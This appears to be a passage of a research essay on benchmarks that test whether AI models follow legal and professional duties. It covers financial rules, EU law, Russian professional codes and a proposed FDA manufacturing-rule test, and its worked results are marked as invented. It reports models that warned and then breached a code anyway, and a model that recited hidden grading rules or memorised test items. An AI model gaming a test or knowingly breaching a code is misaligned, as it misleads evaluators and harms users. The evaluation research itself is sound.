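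The score is 1 minus the weighted average of these marks, with a weight of 5 for a rule that uses "must" or "shall" and 1.5 for one that uses "should". If a model breaks a "must" rule in one of the four situations and a "should" rule in all four, its score is 1 − (5 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 1) / 6.5 = 0.58.

On the financial conduct rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.51 and GPT-4o 0.49. These are older models, and the scores are based on at most 46 rules. Across all the documents, using a different judge raised the average score by 0.037 in one case and lowered it by 0.098 in another, but barely changed the ranking of models. The extraction step tended to drop qualifying clauses, so a model that correctly relied on an exception could lose marks.

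Rhodes and Singer selected the 46 rules from 181 financial conduct obligations. They kept an obligation only if an AI system could comply with it or violate it in a single response or tool call, which excluded those that a firm, a committee or a records system carries out. Only 25.4% passed, compared with 68.0% of the obligations in the behavior guidelines that AI companies publish for their own models. The filter makes sense for testing a chatbot's conduct, but it removes many of the duties that a compliance adviser should know, such as keeping records, so a model could score 1.0 and still never tell a new broker to set up a records system.

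### Lawful and unlawful choices under EU law

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents act lawfully when the user has asked for nothing illegal. Its 600 requests, which a model expanded from 60 written by people, cover data protection, discrimination, copyright, competition, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. The agent can carry out each request lawfully or unlawfully. A program checks the values the agent enters in its tool calls against a rubric that cites the relevant law.

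Of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash acted lawfully most often, in 55.3% of runs, and Qwen3 14B least often, in 38.1%. Size gave no clear advantage, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 52.7% and the 32-billion version 45.1%. Adding the relevant articles and an order to comply to Gemini's instructions made a negligible difference, so lack of access to the law doesn't seem to have been the main problem, although the uncertainty is wide.

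The benchmark is weaker at detecting skipped steps because it discards every run in which the agent didn't call the necessary tool. In the worst category, only about 30% of runs remained. The benchmark would therefore neither penalize an agent that forgot a required tool call nor credit one that stopped to ask for a person's consent.

All seven models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published scores for newer ones on this test. Results from CXBench and BABA-Bench, which include models from 2026, suggest that the gap between outcome and procedure has not closed.

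### Prohibitions and obligations in professional codes

Codes of professional ethics include both prohibitions and obligations, so they allow a direct comparison between the two. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,433 requests that conflict with clauses of 15 Russian professional codes, for notaries, auditors, doctors and others. Each is paired with a similar but legitimate request to detect models that refuse everything. Models receive the request without the code, and an answer conforms if it doesn't conflict with the clause.

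Of the 14 model versions tested on 279 of these requests, three did much better than the rest: Claude Sonnet 5 conformed on 84.9% of the requests, and two Qwen3.6 models on 71.7% and 60.9%. The other eleven conformed on 28.7% of requests to break a prohibition but only 14.3% of requests to breach an obligation. All eleven showed this gap, and it appeared in every subject area that had both kinds of clause. The top three conformed at similar rates on both kinds of request, 73.1% for prohibitions and 70.5% for obligations.

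Anichkov and colleagues attribute the gap to the form of the request. A request to breach an obligation typically asks for a text that leaves something out, such as a client statement with one total where the code requires separate items. This looks like ordinary editing, and the weaker models don't recognize the omission as a breach.

Another possible explanation is that safety training makes models cautious, and a request to do something forbidden probably looks more harmful than a request for a shorter document. Anichkov and colleagues concede that their ranking mostly measures caution, since differences in refusals account for about 77% of the variation between models. But refusals explain only about half of the gap between the two kinds of clause. Across all 14 models, the refusal rate was 6.3 points higher for prohibitions, as was the rate of carrying out the request in an acceptable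 form, by 5.5 points.

Some breaches could also come from ignorance. A model can guess from general ethics that a notary must not reveal a client's secrets, but it has to have learned the code to know which items a statement must list. Anichkov and colleagues didn't test whether the models could state the clauses they breached, so their data can't separate this explanation from the first.

In some failures, the models had clearly recognized the problem. They added a warning without refusing in 551 answers, and 400 of those (73%) still contained the text that broke the code. Reasoning made this worse for the two Qwen3.6 models, halving their refusals. These two models refused 44 requests only when not reasoning, and when reasoning they answered 21 of those with a warning followed by the breach.

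## What would a test that catches omitted obligations look like?

No published test appears to check a model's knowledge of the same regulatory duties in several ways, so none can show whether the model didn't know a duty it omitted or just didn't mention it. A test could do this using an invented firm with six employees that makes a non-sterile anti-itch cream from ingredients it buys from suppliers and sells it through shops without a prescription. The label limits use to four times a day.

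The duties come from eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (21 CFR Part 211), the US manufacturing rules for finished drugs. Which duties apply depends on the details of the firm. For example, FDA would not enforce the expiration date requirement if the cream's label set no dosage limit and the firm had data showing that the cream stays stable for three years.

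### From the regulation to an inventory

The tester goes through Part 211 paragraph by paragraph and makes an entry for each duty. The table shows four entries, with illustrative severity grades from 1 to 3.

| Duty | Wording in Part 211 | Trigger | Exception | Severity | Text last changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the process | 211.110(a): procedures "to validate the performance of those manufacturing processes" | Making a drug for sale | Concurrent release, in rare cases | 3 | 2008 |
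| Test the identity of every ingredient | 211.84(d)(1): the firm must run a test "to verify the identity of each component" | Receiving an ingredient | None, though a supplier's report can replace the other tests | 3 | 2008 |
| Review batch records | 211.192: review by the quality control unit "before a batch is released or distributed" | Finishing a batch | None | 2 | 1978 |
| Keep a record of complaints | 211.198(b): "A written record of each complaint shall be maintained" | Receiving a complaint, written or oral | None | 1 | 2003 |

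The paragraphs of the regulation don't match the duties one to one. FDA's 2011 guidance traces process validation to 211.100(a) and 211.110(a), and to rules on sampling, equipment and the regular review of records. Conversely, 211.84(d) contains several duties. The tester therefore needs a fixed rule for counting duties, such as one entry for each action with its own trigger. Singh and colleagues had two of their ten procedures checked a second time. The text supported every step in their graphs, but in four places the graphs combined steps that could have been separate. They warn that scores depend on such choices.

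Enforcement practice can guide the severity grades. For drugs that need approval before sale, FDA's enforcement guide on process validation tells staff to consider seizing batches shipped despite significant validation deficiencies. FDA's warning letter to Purolea can help check the inventory. Besides the missing validation, it cites the firm for not testing finished products for microbes, not testing the identity of ingredients, and not reviewing batch records before release. The cream maker has all of these duties too, so an inventory without them is incomplete.

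### Two experts and their disagreements

Two experts in manufacturing rules then check the draft. People reviewing a list rarely notice what it lacks, so each expert should first list the firm's duties without seeing the draft or the other's work. The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many duties both experts missed. Suppose one expert lists 34 duties and the other 33, with 28 in common, so together they have found 39. The first expert found 28 of the second's 33 duties, or 85%, so the first list probably covers about 85% of all the duties. That would make the total about 40, meaning both experts missed about one. The true total may be higher, because experts tend to overlook the same obscure duties.

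A panel of two graders is likely to be less reliable than a larger one. *SoK*, a survey of how people grade open-text legal answers (not the retrieval survey with the same short title), describes a 1968 study of 17 US law professors. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. By the standard formula for averaging graders, two professors would reach 2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58) = 0.73.

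Measuring obligation coverage requires judging whether an answer contains a given point, and experts also disagree about that. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), medical experts agreed only moderately on whether answers stated particular claims (Krippendorff's alpha 0.53). Agreement ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology.

The wording of a criterion can add to the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians grading answers to medical questions disagreed in 21% of cases in family medicine and 24% in emergency medicine. They disagreed somewhat more often when a criterion used more normative language, though wording explained little of the variation. Part 211 is full of such language. Under 211.165(b), a batch that must be free of harmful microbes needs "appropriate laboratory testing, as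 necessary", and two experts could easily disagree about whether that requires testing every batch of a cream.

Yu and colleagues settled disagreements about their rule cards by discussion and vote. This produces a clean answer key but hides which entries were in doubt. A better test would mark the disputed duties and report the score with and without them. If the experts disagreed about four of 40 duties, and a model raised 12 of the others but none of the disputed ones, its score would be 30% with the disputed duties and 33% without.

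### Dating each rule

Part 211 also covered firms that fill oxygen cylinders until 18 December 2025, when FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Certification, Postmarketing Safety Reporting, and Labeling* (2024) took effect and gave medical gases their own manufacturing regulations. The new regulations don't require time limits on production, because gases generally don't degrade, but they do require a working gauge on portable cryogenic containers. A model that had learned only the older rules could therefore list an obsolete duty for an oxygen firm and omit a new one.

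The dates printed in the eCFR can mislead a tester. The note under section 211.1, which now excludes medical gases, gives 18 June 2024, the date FDA published the change. The change took effect 18 months later, so a tester who relied on the note would have marked correct answers wrong in the meantime. Each inventory entry needs the effective date from the published rule, and an end date if the duty lapses. Each prompt should also state the date for which the user wants advice.

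Some proposed changes never become law. FDA's *Drug Establishment Registration and Drug Listing Requirements* (2026), proposed in July 2026, would let a firm that makes drugs at several locations register as a single establishment. The tester should track this proposal but not score it as a duty, and a model that presents it as binding has made a commission error.

FDA's reading of a rule can also change while the text stays the same. The text of 211.100(a) dates from 1978, but FDA replaced its 1987 guidance on validation in 2011. The inventory should therefore record which guidance the experts relied on.

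### One duty, asked three ways

The test covers each duty with a direct question, an open question that asks for a list, and a drafting task. For the duty to test each ingredient's identity, the list question and the drafting task describe the same situation. The firm is about to make its first 5,000 tubes, each ingredient arrives with a supplier's certificate of analysis, and staff take it straight to the mixing room.

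| Form | Prompt | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "If a supplier provides a certificate of analysis, must a US drug maker still test each ingredient's identity?" | Yes |
| Open list question | The facts, then "Which federal manufacturing requirements apply to us at this stage?" | The list includes an identity test by the firm |
| Drafting task | The facts, then "Write the master production record for this cream." | The record, or a note with it, tells the firm to test each ingredient's identity before use |

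The test can check each duty in three ways: ask about it directly, ask the model to list the duties that apply in a scenario, and ask it to write a draft for the same scenario. Because the facts are the same in the last two forms, a missing fact can't explain why a model lists a duty but leaves it out of the draft. The experts decide beforehand which duties a competent adviser would raise in each scenario, and a vague line such as "use only approved ingredients" gets no credit. Eight scenarios, each testing five duties, cover an inventory of 40. Every prompt starts a new conversation, since the direct question gives away the answer to the other two.

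The tester runs each prompt twice, once closed-book and once with retrieval from a frozen copy of Part 211 and FDA's guidance. The retrieval prompt should allow the model to add duties from memory. The system should also log the retrieved passages, so the tester can tell whether the search missed a duty or found it and the model left it out.

To isolate the effect of size, the test should use one family of models, such as Qwen3.5 at 9, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Running each with and without retrieval gives six set-ups.

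### Duties that don't apply

A model could cover every obligation by reciting all of Part 211, so the test needs control cases, which are real requirements that don't apply to the firm. Part 211 contains many of these, and each can be paired with a firm it does apply to.

| Requirement | Binds | Does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Test every batch for sterility, 211.167(a) | A maker of sterile injections | The cream maker |
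| Use tamper-evident packaging, 211.132 | A maker of cough syrup sold on open shelves | The cream maker, because skin products are exempt |
| Print an expiration date, 211.137 | The cream maker | A maker of a homeopathic cream |
| Follow Part 211 at all, 211.1(a) | The cream maker | A firm that fills oxygen cylinders |

The homeopathic pair is a good test because the exemption is only partial. FDA told Purolea that nothing in the Act exempts homeopathic drugs from the adulteration requirements, but the regulation does exempt them from expiration dating. A model that treats homeopathic drugs as exempt from everything or from nothing will fail this pair or others like it.

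Even with controls, a test scored by F1 can favor a model that lists everything. Suppose the test has 40 real duties and 20 controls. A model that lists all 60 has 100% coverage and 67% precision, for an F1 of 80%. A more careful model that lists 24 real duties and 2 controls has 60% coverage and 92% precision, for an F1 of 73%. Subtracting the share of controls listed from the coverage reverses the order. The first model scores 100% − 100% = 0, and the careful one scores 60% − 10% = 50%.

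### Invented results, worked through

The numbers in this table are invented. They show what one mid-sized model might do closed-book.

| Form | Real duties stated, of 40 | 95% interval | Controls wrongly included, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 36 | 77–96% | 4 |
| Open list question | 24 | 45–74% | 2 |
| Drafting task | 12 | 18–45% | 1 |

Assume that the model lists every duty it raises in a draft, and confirms every duty it lists. The 40 duties then fall into four groups:

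- 4 that the model doesn't know (40 − 36)
- 12 that it knows but doesn't list (36 − 24)
- 12 that it lists but doesn't volunteer (24 − 12)
- 12 that it raises without prompting

This model would score 90% on a benchmark of direct questions, but a user who asked only for documents would hear about 30% of the duties. Duties it misses even when asked directly suggest ignorance, and those it confirms but doesn't list suggest failed recall. Duties it lists but doesn't volunteer could reflect either failed recall or withholding. Real results won't be nested so neatly, so the tester should record each duty's result in all three forms instead of subtracting totals.

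The controls also allow a correction to the first figure. The model wrongly confirmed 4 of the 20 controls, a rate of 20%. If it also confirms about 20% of the real duties it doesn't know, the share it knows is K, where K + 0.2 × (1 − K) = 0.9. That gives K = 0.875, or 35 duties, so about five are unknown instead of four.

The same table for the retrieval runs would show where access to the rulebook helps. If retrieval increased the number of duties the model listed from 24 to 32, but the number it mentioned in drafts only from 12 to 13, it would have improved the model's answers to questions and done almost nothing for a user like Purolea's owner.

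### How many duties are enough?

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which remain reasonable for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. For a share p of n duties, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 of 40, the interval is (0.348 ± 0.150) / 1.096, or about 18% to 45%. Testing 40 duties is therefore enough to expose a serious weakness, since the model leaves out more than half of such duties when nobody asks, but too few to tell whether it raises a fifth of them or nearly half. If the share stayed at 30%, 160 duties would give an interval of 23% to 38%, and 320 duties would give 25% to 35%. A small cream maker may not have 320 separate duties under Part 211, so a larger test would probably have to add other rules, such as those on registration and labeling, or other kinds of firm.

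Asking about the same 40 duties in eight different wordings would not be enough. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of drawing 100 math problems. The standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates.

Duties that share a drafting task overlap in a similar way, because a model that adds a legal note to one draft may cover several duties at once. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of duties per task and ρ measures how similar the results within a task are. With five duties per task and a guess of ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8. The 40 duties carry as much information as 22 independent ones, and the interval widens to 15–51%, so the tester could no longer rule out that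 the model raises half of the duties. Qiu shows that a pilot, or other systems' earlier results on the same test, can give a good estimate of ρ before the main run.

Comparing two models on the same duties takes fewer items than measuring each one precisely. Suppose a small model's answers include 12 duties and a larger model's include 18. If the larger model's 18 include all of the small model's 12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 on an exact test of the duties where they differ). If the larger model's answers include eight duties that the small model's omit, but omit two that the small model's include, the totals are the same but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.11).

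### Repeated runs

A model may mention the identity test in one draft and leave it out of the next, so one run per prompt isn't enough to show how reliably it mentions a given duty. Repeated runs do much less to make the overall score more precise. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval around a score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most.

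They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs to measure the variation, then spending the remaining money on more problems. They also warn against pooling runs. With four runs per duty, pooling would turn 12 of 40 into 48 of 160 and narrow the interval to 23–38%, even though the tester had examined no new duties.

Their distinction between a fixed set of problems and a wider population also applies here. If the 40 duties are everything that Part 211 requires of the cream maker, the only uncertainty about this firm comes from variation between runs. The Wilson interval is for a broader claim, such as how often the model raises the duties of small drug makers in general, and it assumes the 40 are a fair sample of those duties.

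Repeated runs may help more in this test than they did in the one by Zhou and colleagues. Drafts probably vary more between runs than short programs do, and Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random.

### Keeping the test out of training data

Models sometimes learn a benchmark's questions and answers in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) let four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, keep writing after they answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other questions and answers from the same tests, including 96% of HumanEval (programming problems) and 85% of OpenBookQA (science questions). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0% of OpenBookQA. Counting the leaked items as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the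 four models.

Leaked grading criteria would undermine the drafting tasks most. A model that had seen the rubric for the cream's production record could add the identity test every time, and the tester would record it as unprompted. The same researchers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden grading rules in 9 of 63 computer tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

Part 211 is public, and a model that learned it in training has exactly the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that earlier access counts as contamination only if it lets a model reach the score without the ability the score is meant to show. They describe five routes to contamination and argue that a private test set closes only one. Outside coders who applied their scheme agreed poorly, so it is more useful as a checklist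 than for classifying cases.

A model could still learn an answer from public writing about the material behind a question. Since April 2026, articles have linked Purolea, a small maker of homeopathic skin products, with missing process validation. A test firm that closely resembled Purolea could prompt a model to recall that story, so it is better to test a different product. A model could also find answers during the test, so the retrieval system should search only the frozen documents and have no web access.

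Models can also learn the pattern of a test without seeing its items. The tester can write new scenarios for each round and run some old ones alongside them. If a model does much better on the old scenarios, leakage is a likely reason. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a checklist for benchmark designers, recommends holding back some items and building leakage checks into the benchmark. The inventory can be public because it only restates the law, but the scenarios and the list of duties each one tests should stay private.

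### What it would cost

Expert time would be the main expense. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, calls domain experts expensive and slow, and advises screening experts' instructions before they start work. It cites an analysis in which 77% of guidelines for human evaluators had at least one common flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear rating scale.

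The prices in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose the two experts each spend half an hour on every entry at $150 an hour. Each entry then costs $150, and the 40 duties and 20 controls cost $9,000 in total. Suppose also that answering and grading all three forms of an entry costs 50 cents per run of a set-up.

These prices can also be used to estimate how many times to repeat the test. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs is √(r × cost of an item / cost of a run), where r is the variance between runs divided by the variance between items. They measured r at 0.28. The six set-ups share the inventory, so each one's share of an entry's cost is $25, and the formula gives √(0.28 × 25 / 0.50) = 3.7, or about four runs. If drafts vary more from run to run than programs do, r is larger and more runs are worthwhile.

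Four runs of six set-ups on 60 entries cost $720. Model judges make mistakes, so an expert should also check a sample of their decisions. The judges make 2,880 decisions, because each set-up needs 60 on the lists and 60 on the drafts in each run. Checking a tenth of them at two minutes each takes almost ten hours and costs $1,440. The total is $11,160, and 94% of it goes to experts. Narrowing the interval to 25–35% would require 320 applicable duties in the inventory instead of 40, which would raise the experts' bill for those entries from $6,000 to $48,000.
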